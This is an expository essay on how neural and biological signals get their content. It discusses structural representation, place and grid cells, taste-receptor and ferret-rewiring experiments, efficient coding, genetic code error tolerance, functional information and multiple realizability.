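Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, deny that the thermostat needs this match. They imagine altering the strip so that its shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C. The thermostat still works as long as each temperature produces its own shape and each shape has the right effect on the furnace, whatever order the shapes come in. An ordered strip is convenient for the engineer, because one contact can separate all the colder temperatures from all the warmer ones. So the order helps explain why the strip suits its job, even if it doesn't give the strip content.

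A driverless car invented by Robert Cummins is a better example for O'Brien. A pin runs along a slot in a card and steers the front wheels. As the car moves, its back wheels pull the card past the pin, so a bend in the slot turns the car. If the slot matches the track and the car starts in the right place, it reaches the end without hitting the sides, although it has no sensors to detect them. It would crash if the slot were cut for another track.

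Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would say that the match between the card and the track causes the car's success, while the card alone causes its movements. Changing the card and the track together would change how the car moved but not whether it reached the end. This is a good reason to treat the match as a cause. But it doesn't fully support O'Brien's first claim, which was about behaviour and not success, because the slot would steer the car the same way on the wrong track.

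Arbitrary labels can also explain success, since a suitcase tagged 7 reaches London only if suitcases with that tag go there. A structure has the advantage that it can guide behaviour nobody has specifically provided for. A traveller with a map can plan a route between two towns even if nobody has planned one before, but a new destination for suitcases needs a new tag and a new setting on the machine.

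### Place cells

Rats may do something similar. Their hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. That alone is only a correlation, but cells for nearby places also tend to activate each other, so co-activation between cells matches distance between places. Artiga (2026) points out in *Understanding Structural Representations* that the cells are not laid out like a map, since neighbouring cells are no more likely than any other two to stand for neighbouring places.

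When a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes. The sequence can follow a route the rat has already taken ("replay") or one it is about to take, often towards food ("preplay"). Replay compresses the route into about 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Is there a pilot in the brain?*. Shea supposes that the rat chooses a short route by picking the shortest sequence. If so, the rat uses the co-activation of place cells as a stand-in for distance, as a traveller uses centimetres on a map.

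The sequences are well documented, but their role in choosing a route is less certain. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* says only that researchers have postulated that the sequences underlie navigation to distant goals. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experiment that would test this directly. Researchers would distort the co-activation of a rat's place cells by different amounts and see whether greater distortion led to worse performance in a familiar maze.

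*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* cites studies that disabled the hippocampus with drugs and surgery as part of the evidence that the hippocampus supports a cognitive map. But disabling the whole region removes both the individual cells' responses and the relations between them, so these studies can't show which the rat was using. The paper also found that rats can take new routes to a stable goal without a working hippocampus, so a rat that finds a new route isn't necessarily using its place cells.

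### The doughnut in the grid cells

Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places, which form a repeating hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same group, or module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation but shifted relative to one another. So if a rat walks far enough in one direction, the whole module returns to the activity it started with, like an arcade game character who leaves the screen on the right and reappears on the left. The same happens in a second direction. Joining both pairs of opposite edges of such a screen would produce the surface of a doughnut, which mathematicians call a torus.

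In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for this shape in recordings of 7,671 neurons from three rats. The recordings were made while the rats searched for food in a square box, ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept. The researchers identified six modules and, for the recordings in the box, analysed between 65 and 149 cells from each.

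The researchers treated the firing rates of all the cells in a module at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell. Over a session, these points formed a cloud, which they reduced to six dimensions. They then imagined a ball growing around each point and recorded which holes lasted longest as the balls merged. A torus has one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this combination while the rats were in the box, and its features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

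The torus was still there in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module showed no torus in either kind of sleep, perhaps because the researchers had recorded only 72 of its cells. Another showed the torus in slow-wave sleep once the researchers looked only at cells that fire in bursts. Individual cells also kept roughly the same positions on the torus. Between the box and REM sleep, these positions differed by about 32 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells.

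A sleeping rat neither sees the box nor walks around it, so Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections within the network maintain the torus. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same shape in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that rhythmic neural activity plays a key part in producing the torus.

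The torus only partly matches the floor, which is flat and doesn't repeat. A small step by the rat produces a small movement on the torus, but each point on the torus corresponds to many places. To tell those places apart, the brain would have to combine modules with different spacings. If one pattern repeated every 30 centimetres and another every 50, the two together would repeat only every 150. A clock's minute hand likewise points to the same place every hour, so we need the hour hand to tell three o'clock from four.

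These recordings are strong evidence that the structure exists, but they don't show that the rat uses it. The study didn't test whether distorting the torus would make a rat get lost. The torus describes which combinations of firing occur and how they are related, but the brain areas that receive this activity could respond to each combination separately, as the thermostat could with its scrambled strip.

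Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, much like a map, but Artiga warns that the brain may have this layout just because short connections use less energy. If so, moving the cells without changing their connections would not change what the animal sees. Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that if structural representations are parts of neural mechanisms, they must be observable in neural activity. Gardner and colleagues observed a structure, but it would take an intervention to show that the structure represents anything.

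The evidence that the brain uses such structure is somewhat better in people. Shea cites a 2014 study by Ian Charest and colleagues, in which individuals differed in how similar they judged various objects to be. The similarities among each person's own patterns of brain activity predicted that person's judgements. This suggests that people rely on relations between the patterns when they compare objects, though the evidence is still correlational.

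### Four firing patterns and four places

Even a perfect match in structure may mean very little. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised this objection to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. According to Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?*, the objection is that Russell's view is "either trivial or false". Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, explain that any structure will fit the world if the world contains enough objects.

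Suppose a corridor has a door, a water bottle, a lamp and some food, in that order, and a rat has four firing patterns, numbered 1 to 4. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the patterns with the places. To preserve the relation "next to", we need a relation between patterns, which we can call "linked", that holds exactly when the corresponding places are next to each other. Here are three of the pairings:

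| Door | Water | Lamp | Food | Patterns that count as linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 and 4, 4 and 1, 1 and 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 and 3, 3 and 2, 2 and 4 |

We can define "linked" in each row as the relation that holds between the pairs in the last column. Each of these pairings then preserves the structure of the corridor, and the same method works for the other 21 pairings. As with Putnam's rock, we have chosen the definition to get the result. We have learned only that the rat has as many firing patterns as the corridor has places.

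Shea's remedy is to restrict which relations count. Later processing in the brain must respond systematically to the relation between patterns, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter to the animal's task. Suppose that patterns 1 and 2 tend to set each other off, as do 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, but no other pairs, and that the rat plans its route by following these connections. Only two of the 24 pairings now preserve the structure: the one in the first row and its mirror image, which assigns 4 to the door and 1 to the food. Both fit the connections equally well, but if pattern 1 usually fires at the door, that correlation rules out the mirror image.

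Shea adds that the relation must exist independently of how later processes react to the vehicles. Otherwise we could call two patterns "linked" whenever the rat reacted to them in similar ways, and arbitrary relations would count again. His condition also excludes some accidental matches. For example, we could define a relation among monkeys' alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes that matches how high off the ground each predator usually is. There is no evidence that the monkeys respond to this relation, so on Shea's theory it represents nothing.

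The remedy answers Newman's objection, but it makes content depend heavily on use, and Artiga suspects that use contributes more to content than structure does. He points out that even a simple association can exploit a structure. When a bee learns to link yellow with nectar, the connection between two of its internal states matches a lasting connection in the world. If a child had painted the flowers pink, the bee would have learned a link that failed once the paint was gone. The match therefore matters to the bee's success, but few defenders of structural representation would call this association a map.

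Defenders of structural accounts could add requirements, such as that the animal can use the structure to plan when the places are out of sight. But Artiga argues that planning for absent places is by itself a good sign of representation, so the structure may not be what makes these cases convincing.

Resemblance may still play a role. A car with the wrong card uses it exactly as a car with the right card does, but crashes. Shea also imagines adding a new place cell that connects to the others but doesn't itself respond to any location. He thinks it would represent a place because of those connections, as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a place by its distance from other dots. If he is right, structure can give a cell content that correlation does not, although the other cells must already have content.

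An orderly match can also be useful when it isn't a structural representation. A honeybee follows one dance at a time and does not compare it with others, so Shea says the relations between dances represent nothing. But because similar dances indicate similar directions, a slightly inaccurate dance still sends the bees in nearly the right direction. If the dances were arbitrary labels, a small mistake could send them anywhere. Resemblance therefore seems to explain why a vehicle suits its content more often than it explains why the vehicle has that content.

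### Portraits and bad maps

The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that resemblance, like covariation, runs in both directions. The Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he doesn't represent it. O'Brien replies that the direction of representation depends on use. The portrait makes people think of the Duke, and a mental vehicle changes how an animal behaves towards the thing it represents. In the same way, the card guides the car along the track, but nothing uses the track to find its way around the card. This reply works only because O'Brien never claimed that resemblance was sufficient for representation.

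O'Brien gives a similar answer to the worry that the strip's curvatures match anything that varies in the same pattern as the temperature. The thermostat's behaviour ties the strip to the room's temperature, and resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature stands for. But the thermostat's behaviour also affects the gas bill, so he still has to say which of its effects count, much as Millikan and Neander had to for the toad.

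A different objection is that resemblance comes in degrees, whereas a belief is true or false. Jacobson's *Anxiety about the internal* therefore argues that similarity doesn't provide truth conditions. A reader of her post replied that it can at least provide accuracy conditions. A toddler's toy plane is a less accurate model of a particular aircraft than a hobbyist's, but there is no point at which a model stops being false and becomes true. Greater accuracy isn't always better, either. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski note that a map with too much detail can be slow to use.

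Jacobson's objection is stronger against overall resemblance than against Shea's theory. On Shea's account, when two place cells activate each other, their co-activation represents that two particular places are close together. Given a standard for what counts as close, that is either true or false. Similarly, a map that puts Cardiff west of Swansea is wrong about their relative positions, however closely it matches the rest of Wales. But something other than resemblance must make it a map of Wales, or it might be a better map of somewhere else.

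## Experiments on why a signal carries one content and not another

Most neurons signal with much the same kind of electrical pulse, whether they respond to sugar, to poison or to an edge, so someone who saw only a recording of the pulses could not tell which it was. The content of the pulses may depend on the cell itself, perhaps on its chemistry, or on the connections that bring signals in or carry them onwards. It may also depend on how the cell's responses match the frequency of different things in the animal's surroundings. Biologists can partly separate these possibilities because they can change a cell's receptors or wiring and leave most of the rest alone.

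### A bitter receptor in a sweet cell

Some taste cells on a mouse's tongue respond to sweet substances and others to bitter ones. They detect these substances with receptors, which are proteins that activate the cell when particular chemicals bind to them. Sweet receptors normally occur in sweet cells and bitter receptors in bitter cells, so it is hard to tell whether a mouse likes sugar because of the receptor that sugar binds to or the cell that the receptor is in.

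In the early 2000s, the laboratories of Charles Zuker and Nicholas Ryba gave the taste cells of mice receptors that those cells do not normally make. One was a modified opioid receptor that responds to spiradoline, a synthetic drug that mice can't normally taste. Another was a human receptor for phenyl-β-D-glucopyranoside, a compound that tastes strongly bitter to people but that ordinary mice barely respond to. The researchers then measured how readily the mice licked or drank each substance.

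| Receptor added | Type of cell | Substance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified opioid receptor | Sweet | Spiradoline | Attraction |
| Modified opioid receptor | Bitter | Spiradoline | Avoidance |
| Human bitter receptor | Sweet | The glucopyranoside | Attraction |
| Human bitter receptor | Bitter | The glucopyranoside | Avoidance |

The mice engineered to make the opioid receptor in their bitter cells did so only when their food contained the antibiotic doxycycline. Without doxycycline, they ignored spiradoline even at 100 times the concentration that repelled them when they ate the antibiotic. Ordinary mice that ate doxycycline also ignored spiradoline, so the antibiotic alone does not explain the aversion.

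The receptor determines which substances activate the cell, but in these experiments the type of cell determined whether the mice sought or avoided a substance. When the researchers deleted the main receptor for cycloheximide, a bitter poison, the mice tolerated far higher concentrations of it but avoided other bitter substances as usual.

In another experiment, researchers began with mice that could not taste anything sweet or bitter because they lacked an enzyme that taste cells need. They then restored the enzyme only in cells that make one particular bitter receptor. They did this with three different receptors, and each time the mice again avoided the whole range of bitter substances. Each bitter cell must therefore have many kinds of bitter receptor, and its firing alone doesn't show whether the mouse has tasted quinine or strychnine. If the firing has a content, it is something as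 general as "bitter", "poisonous" or "spit this out". The experiments don't show which of these it is, just as recordings from the toad's brain didn't show whether the content was "food" or "worm-like".

Mice with the human receptor in their sweet cells provide a clear case for theories of error. Firing in those cells carries information about the glucopyranoside as well as about sugar, so a theory based on correlation alone would have to count both as part of what the firing means. On Millikan's theory, the firing means roughly that there is nourishing food on the tongue, because that is what made licking useful to the mouse's ancestors. The engineered mouse therefore makes a mistake, on this theory, when it laps up the glucopyranoside.

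The review *Sweet Taste Is Complex* restates the main lesson that the behaviour depends on the cell, not the receptor. It adds that researchers still debate how the tongue conveys taste quality to the brain, partly because they have since found taste cells that respond to several kinds of taste.

Moving a receptor between sweet and bitter cells does not show whether a cell's chemistry or its connections to neurons determine how the mouse responds, because the cells differ in both and the move changes neither. Later work in Zuker's laboratory separated the two. When a taste cell dies, its replacement uses guidance molecules to find the right neuron to connect to. The researchers engineered bitter cells to make the guidance molecule that sweet cells normally use. According to the Kavli Foundation's *How the Tongue Keeps Its Tastes Straight*, these mice did not avoid bitter water, although normal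 mice did.

A bitter cell can keep its receptors and still fail to cause aversion if it connects to the wrong neurons. This result is harder to interpret than the receptor swaps, because failing to avoid bitter water doesn't show that the mice liked it, and they may have received a weak or mixed signal. Still, it counts against the idea that something inside a bitter cell makes its signal aversive wherever the signal goes.

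### Licking water as if it were sugar

In *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015) stimulated the taste cortex of mice directly, bypassing the tongue. Sweet and bitter substances activate separate areas of this cortex, about 2 millimetres apart. The researchers used a virus to give neurons in one of these areas a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could make them fire.

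When the laser stimulated the bitter area, thirsty mice almost stopped licking plain water. Under strong light, some gagged and tried to clean their mouths. The researchers tested the sweet area in mice that had already drunk and had little interest in water. The laser came on only while a mouse was licking, and these mice licked eagerly to keep it on. Mice also came to prefer a chamber where the laser stimulated the sweet area and to avoid one where it stimulated the bitter area. Other mice, given a virus that made their neurons fluorescent but not sensitive to light, showed no preference, so the virus and the laser light were not enough to produce one.

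Peng and colleagues repeated the licking tests on mice born unable to taste sweet or bitter because of a mutation, and the laser had the same effects. The areas' roles in behaviour therefore seem largely innate, unlike the meanings of the flags in the signalling game.

But a mouse might lick more because the stimulation is pleasant in some general way, even if it is nothing like sweetness. *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system* (2018) distinguishes a taste's identity from its valence, which is whether it attracts or repels. It reports that the sweet and bitter areas of cortex send fibres to separate parts of the amygdala, another brain region, and that these fibres carry the signals for attraction and aversion. The laser could therefore have increased licking by affecting valence alone.

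Peng and colleagues had designed a test to rule this out. They first confirmed that stimulating the sweet area made a group of mice lick more. They then trained the same mice to keep licking after tasting something bitter or slightly salty, and to stop after tasting something sweet. A mouse that licked correctly got water, and one that failed to stop got a puff of air at its eye. Mice like slightly salty water and dislike bitter water, so they could not succeed by continuing only after tastes they liked.

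Once the mice were right at least 80% of the time, the researchers gave them slightly salty water and stimulated the sweet area as they tasted it. The mice stopped licking, as they had learned to do for sweet things. The same stimulation had earlier made them lick more, so this result is hard to explain if stimulation only made licking pleasant. The mice might have stopped because the taste seemed strange, but a further experiment makes that less likely. When the researchers used a drug to silence the bitter area on both sides of the brain, trained mice could no longer reliably identify bitter substances but could still identify sweet ones. When the sweet area was silenced, they could no longer reliably identify sweet substances but could still identify bitter ones. The mice recovered once the drug had washed out, and injecting salt water instead of the drug made no significant difference.

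*The Insula and Taste Learning*, a review, raises two doubts about fixed sweet and bitter areas. The laser may also have activated nearby neurons that process pleasure or the state of the gut. And mice that can't taste sweetness still learn to prefer sugar to water, apparently because of its calories, so taste isn't the only thing that attracts mice to sugar. These doubts apply more to the simple licking tests than to the test with salty water, where the mice had to treat the stimulation as one taste and not another.

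These experiments do not show what the mice felt. Zuker told the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that a mouse with its bitter area stimulated "thinks it is tasting bitter". The experiments support this if it means that the mouse classifies the stimulation with bitter substances and reacts accordingly. But two mice could sort tastes in the same way and gag at the same ones even if bitterness felt different to each. If some philosophers are right, one of them could do all this and feel nothing. More trials would not remove that doubt, because they would provide only more evidence of behaviour.

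### Ferrets with rerouted eyes

The taste experiments mostly changed what activated a pathway and left its later connections alone. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT gave a brain area a different kind of input. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the retina grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed with signals from the eyes.

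In a normal visual cortex, cells that prefer edges at the same angle form groups, and the groups form an orderly map. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reported similar groups in the auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets, though the map was less orderly. A cell much like the edge-sensitive neuron can therefore develop in a part of the brain that would normally respond to sound.

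*Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) tested whether ferrets could use visual signals rerouted to the auditory cortex. The researchers rewired the ferrets' brains on only one side, then trained them to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During training, the lights appeared where the normal side of the brain would process them. The researchers then destroyed what remained of the usual visual pathway on the rewired side and showed the ferrets lights that could reach the cortex there only through the auditory thalamus. The ferrets usually went to the spout for lights, but they no longer did so reliably after the researchers removed the auditory cortex on that side.

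The ferrets could also distinguish stripes of different widths through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than normal ferrets can. This is good evidence that the auditory cortex had come to carry visual information that the ferrets could use. It is weaker evidence that the lights looked to them the way lights normally do, because a ferret with only two spouts to choose from could show that the signal was more like a light than a sound, but not that it was unlike both.

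The auditory pathway became an imperfect copy of the visual one. Its map was less orderly, and later work in Sur's laboratory found that animals learned to fear a visual cue differently when the signal went through the auditory pathway. Where the signal went next apparently still mattered, as in the taste experiments.

The researchers tested different things in the ferrets and the mice, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The mouse's taste cortex had its role before the mouse had tasted anything, while the ferret's auditory cortex took on a role from its input. Peng and colleagues looked for responses in mice that are ready at birth or soon after, such as gagging, and these may depend on fixed connections to other areas. The ferrets had to choose a spout, a task evolution had not prepared them for. They had lived with the new input since shortly after birth, so they had plenty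 of time to learn what they could use it for.

### When a brain area keeps its old role

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë ask why a cortical area that receives rerouted input sometimes takes on the role of that input ("cortical deference") and sometimes keeps its old role ("cortical dominance"). The ferrets' auditory cortex seems to have shown deference.

Braille reading is an example of deference in people. In people who have been blind from an early age, reading Braille activates the visual cortex, but they feel the dots rather than see them. Phantom limbs seem to be an example of dominance. Some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. One explanation is that signals from the face now reach the part of the cortex that used to receive signals from the hand, and that activity there is still felt as touch on the hand.

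If both descriptions are right, neither an area's location nor the source of its input always determines what its activity is like for the person. Hurley and Noë suggest that the deciding factor is how the input changes as the person or animal moves. When a rewired ferret turns its head to the left, signals from a lamp shift as they do in ordinary vision, and the ferret can learn to use that pattern. Someone with a phantom hand can't explore a touch on it by moving the hand away or pressing harder. According to *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, this is part of why they hold the wider view that the biological machinery of consciousness is probably brain activity coupled to a body interacting with its environment.

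This fits the ferret results, but it fits taste less well. The mice gagged even though the laser did not reproduce the way a taste changes as food moves around the mouth. Hurley and Noë could reply that gagging is a simple reflex that shows little about experience. The test with salty water is harder for them to dismiss, because the mice had to apply what they had learned about real tastes to stimulation that was not part of their training. Even in the ferrets, the pattern of movement may explain only how the cortex learned its new role. It doesn't follow that the ferret must be interacting with the world when it has the experience.

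Hurley and Noë want to explain why activity in a brain area feels one way and not another, for example like seeing rather than hearing. They don't try to explain why it feels like anything at all.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that brain areas take on new roles. They re-examined many classic studies of animals and patients after blindness, deafness, amputation or stroke, and they argue that part of the problem is how researchers map the cortex. A map often labels each patch of cortex with whatever activates it most. Suppose a patch responds to touch on the hand with 10 units of activity and to touch on the face with 3. The map labels the patch "hand". After the hand is amputated, only the response of 3 to the face remains, so the map now labels the patch "face". The patch responds to the face exactly as it did before, but the new label makes it look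 as if the face has taken over.

Real responses to the face may also grow after an injury. Makin and Krakauer think this growth is more likely to come from strengthening connections that already existed than from the tissue taking on a new function. If the patch always received some signals from the face, then the phantom hand is not simply a case of tissue keeping its old role despite a foreign input.

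Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, found that phantom pain in people who had lost an arm was independent of remapping in the cortex. This is evidence against the theory that a mismatch between the old and new organization of the cortex causes the pain. Because of that theory, phantom pain once seemed to support the idea of a takeover. The finding does not explain why a touch on the face can feel like a touch on the missing hand.

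The ferrets are the hardest case for Makin and Krakauer, because the surgery gave the auditory cortex fibres it would never normally receive. They could reply that the cortex still performs the same kind of calculation. Suppose a circuit responds when one of its inputs is much stronger than a neighbouring input. If the inputs come from the ear, neighbouring inputs correspond to neighbouring pitches, and the circuit detects a sharp change between pitches. If they come from the retina, neighbouring inputs correspond to neighbouring places, and the same circuit detects an edge. The rewired cortex would then be doing the same computation with new contents. Makin and Krakauer would be largely right about what brain tissue can do, but what a circuit represents would still depend on where its inputs come from.

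### A fly's response curve

If a cell carries information about brightness because of its connections, we still need to explain why it responds strongly to one level of brightness and weakly to another. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) traces an influential answer to Horace Barlow, who proposed around 1960 that sensory systems encode their natural stimuli efficiently. Efficient encoding requires responses suited to how often each stimulus occurs.

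Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron’s information capacity*, tested this idea on cells that receive signals from the light receptors in a fly's eye. These cells respond with a smoothly varying voltage instead of pulses. Laughlin measured how often different contrasts, or differences from the average brightness, occur in places where flies live, such as among lakeside plants. He then measured the cells' average response to sudden changes in contrast. If *r*(*s*) is the response to a contrast *s*, *r*max is the largest response and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of natural contrasts, the efficient curve is

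*r*(*s*) = *r*max × ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all contrasts *x* up to *s*

The integral is the cumulative distribution, which gives the proportion of natural contrasts no greater than *s*. If that proportion is 70%, the response to *s* should be 70% of the maximum. The responses Laughlin measured were very close to this curve.

A simplified example shows the advantage. Say that contrasts come in four bands, and compare a cell that gives each band an equal share of its response range with a cell that follows the formula:

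| Contrast | How often it occurs | Range with equal shares | Range with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much darker than average | 5% | 0–25% | 0–5% |
| Slightly darker | 45% | 25–50% | 5–50% |
| Slightly brighter | 45% | 50–75% | 50–95% |
| Much brighter | 5% | 75–100% | 95–100% |

Suppose noise limits the next cell to distinguishing four levels of response, each covering a quarter of the range. With equal shares, the lowest and highest levels each occur only 5% of the time, and the response carries about 1.47 bits on average. With the formula, each level occurs 25% of the time, and the response carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the most that four levels can carry.

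The arrangement that carries more information also loses a distinction. Its lowest level covers everything much darker than average and nearly half of what is only slightly darker, so the next cell can't respond differently to the two. That would be a poor arrangement if a much darker patch usually meant a bird overhead. The most information is not always the most useful information, so Laughlin's curve is best only if every distinction between contrasts is equally worth making.

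The best curve also changes with the circumstances. Some motion-sensitive cells in flies adjust their responses to the range of speeds the fly is currently experiencing. The image may move across the eye at about 50 degrees per second in straight flight and about 2,000 during acrobatics. If a cell adjusted completely, it would respond to 1,000 degrees per second during acrobatics as it does to 25 in straight flight. The adjustment lets the cell use its full range of responses in both cases, but its response alone no longer indicates a definite speed. Later cells would need some other sign of how the fly is flying to determine the speed.

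Laughlin's formula explains why a cell that carries information about contrast has this response curve, but the cell carries that information because it receives signals from light receptors. Efficiency doesn't determine what the response is about. A cell whose response fell as contrast rose could carry as much information as one whose response rose. If the strength of some odour had the same distribution as contrast, the most efficient curve for a smell cell would also have the same shape.

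### Why many misread codons do little harm

In the genetic code, too, whether a signal carries a content is separate from how well it carries it. The triplet GCT codes for the amino acid alanine because of adaptor molecules called transfer RNAs. One end of a transfer RNA pairs with a triplet, and an enzyme attaches an amino acid to the other end. If the enzymes attached different amino acids, the triplets would have different meanings. In nature, this has happened in human mitochondria, which have their own DNA. There, a triplet that normally ends a protein adds the amino acid tryptophan instead.

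In this respect, codons resemble the flags in the signalling game. But cells make errors when they copy and read DNA, and the assignment of amino acids to codons affects how much harm these errors do. *Optimality of the genetic code with respect to protein stability* (2001) explains that a misread codon often gives the same amino acid or a similar one, so the protein's structure and function change relatively little.

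There are nine ways to change one letter of GCT, which codes for the amino acid alanine. To measure their effects, biologists often use an amino acid's "polar requirement" (7.0 for alanine), which is roughly how strongly it prefers water to oil. They square the difference between the values before and after the change so that large differences count for much more than small ones.

| Letter changed | Amino acids that result | Average squared difference from alanine |
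|---|---|---|
| First | Threonine, proline, serine | 0.19 |
| Second | Aspartate, glycine, valine | 12.92 |
| Third | Alanine in all three cases | 0 |

Most of the harm comes from one change, to GAT, which codes for aspartate (13.0). The other two changes to the second letter do much less harm.

Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, made the same kind of calculation for the whole code and compared it with random alternatives that kept the natural code's groups of codons but shuffled which amino acid went with which group. When they counted every kind of error equally, about one random code in 10,000 did better than the natural one. But cells make some errors more often than others. In reading a codon, for example, they tend to mistake the third letter most often and the second least often, so the most common mistakes are often the least harmful. When Freeland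 and Hurst allowed for such biases, only one random code in a million did better.

This doesn't mean the natural code is the best possible. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 groups. If one in a million of them is better than the natural code, there are more than two trillion better codes.

Freeland and Hurst conclude that the code looks like a product of selection. Alternatively, some amino acids may bind more easily to certain triplets. If similar amino acids tended to bind to similar triplets, the code might tolerate errors without having been selected to do so, and its assignments would be less arbitrary than they look. If selection did shape the code, it probably did so mostly early on, since changing one assignment in a modern cell would alter many proteins at once.

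In either case, tolerance of errors isn't what makes GCT stand for alanine, because that tolerance also depends on what the codons one letter away stand for. If a cell's transfer RNAs exchanged the codons for valine and lysine, the cell would still read GCT as alanine, but changing the second letter to T would now give lysine, which differs from alanine much more than valine does. GCT would therefore be a worse codon for alanine while still standing for it.

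Like the bees' dances, the genetic code makes small errors less harmful without being a structural representation. The cell reads each codon separately, without comparing GCT with GTT, so the similarity between them affects the cell only when it misreads one as the other.

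## How much a function depends on its material

A codon helps to build a protein, and the protein then has a job of its own, such as carrying oxygen or breaking down starch. Many different chains of amino acids could do the same job, though the great majority of possible chains could not. In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak suggested using the proportion that could as a measure of how demanding the job is, and he developed the idea with Robert Hazen and others in 2007. If *F* is the share of all possible configurations that do a job to at least a given standard, the job's functional information is

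*I* = −log₂ *F*

If half of the configurations work, the functional information is 1 bit. If one in 1,024 works, it is 10 bits, and if they all work, it is zero.

Anthony Keefe and Szostak had already made the kind of measurement this formula needs. In 2001 they produced about 6 trillion proteins, each with a random stretch of 80 amino acids, and searched for any that bind ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They linked each protein to the RNA that encoded it, exposed the mixture to ATP fixed to a solid support, and kept the proteins that stuck. They then copied the RNA linked to those proteins, made new proteins from it and repeated the process. This produced four families of ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any known natural protein. After allowing for losses along the way, they estimated that roughly 1 in 10¹¹ random proteins can bind ATP. Since log₂ 10¹¹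 is about 36.5, binding ATP takes about 37 bits by this formula.

Specifying one particular chain of 80 amino acids takes much more information, about 346 bits (80 × log₂ 20). Requiring only that the chain bind ATP leaves about 309 of those bits open, so although proteins that bind ATP are rare, about 10⁹³ different chains can do it.

The figure depends on how strict the test is. If only one in a thousand of the successful proteins stayed bound to ATP through a harsher wash, *F* for that test would be 1 in 10¹⁴, and the functional information would rise to about 47 bits. The figure also depends on which configurations we count. Keefe and Szostak's estimate doesn't cover RNA molecules, some of which also bind ATP.

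Functional information doesn't measure meaning. A protein that binds ATP has functional information, but it isn't about ATP. If 1 in 10¹¹ circuits could make a frog snap at the right moments, their functional information would be 37 bits whether the frog's state meant "food" or "small, dark and moving". The function also has to be specified before the formula can be applied, so we can't use the formula to show that a heart's function is to pump rather than to make a sound.

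Nobody can calculate *F* for remembering a face or being in pain, because nobody knows how to list the configurations, and people disagree about the standard they would have to meet. Still, the more precisely we specify a job, the fewer things can do it. Much of the argument over whether silicon could do the work of a brain is about how precisely we should specify that work.

### More than pulses

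Putnam once wrote, "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter." *Mind the matter* (Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte, 2022) quotes this as an extreme statement of multiple realizability. According to the paper, few authors would go so far today, but many still treat the body's material as a mere hardware problem.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a thing does limits what it can be made of. For example, Cao thinks that probably no set of materials could together look green and do everything brain tissue does, even though a brain's colour plays no part in how it works.

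Cao collects evidence that brain tissue does much more than a set of simple switches that either fire or don't. If neurons were only such switches, many materials could replace them. Nitric oxide, a small molecule, diffuses through the tissue and affects cells not directly connected to the one that released it. ATP carries signals between cells as well as energy within them. A single branch of a neuron can release signalling chemicals with little or no effect on the rest of the cell. Astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, directly control some of a fruit fly's behaviour, including its startle response.

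This makes it hard to say what a replacement for a neuron would have to do. Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with chips that had the same inputs and outputs, and thought the person would probably go on speaking as before. Such a chip is easy to imagine if the inputs and outputs are only pulses. If they include nitric oxide, ATP and the changes a cell undergoes through use, the chip would have to absorb and release those molecules and remodel itself as it worked. Even a similar molecule might not work as a substitute. Guanosine chemically resembles adenosine, another of the brain's signals, but their effects on neurons only partly overlap.

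A chip could try to simulate the chemistry instead, but it might be too slow. Simulating less than a millisecond of one interaction between two proteins takes an immense amount of computation. Speed is part of the function, because a brain can only help catch a ball if it works out where the ball will land before it lands.

This evidence makes it implausible that simple switches could do everything a brain does, but it doesn't show that everything a brain does matters to having a mind. Cao's doubts are mainly about all of a brain's activity in ordinary life. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about machines that do very specific tasks under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter for those tasks.

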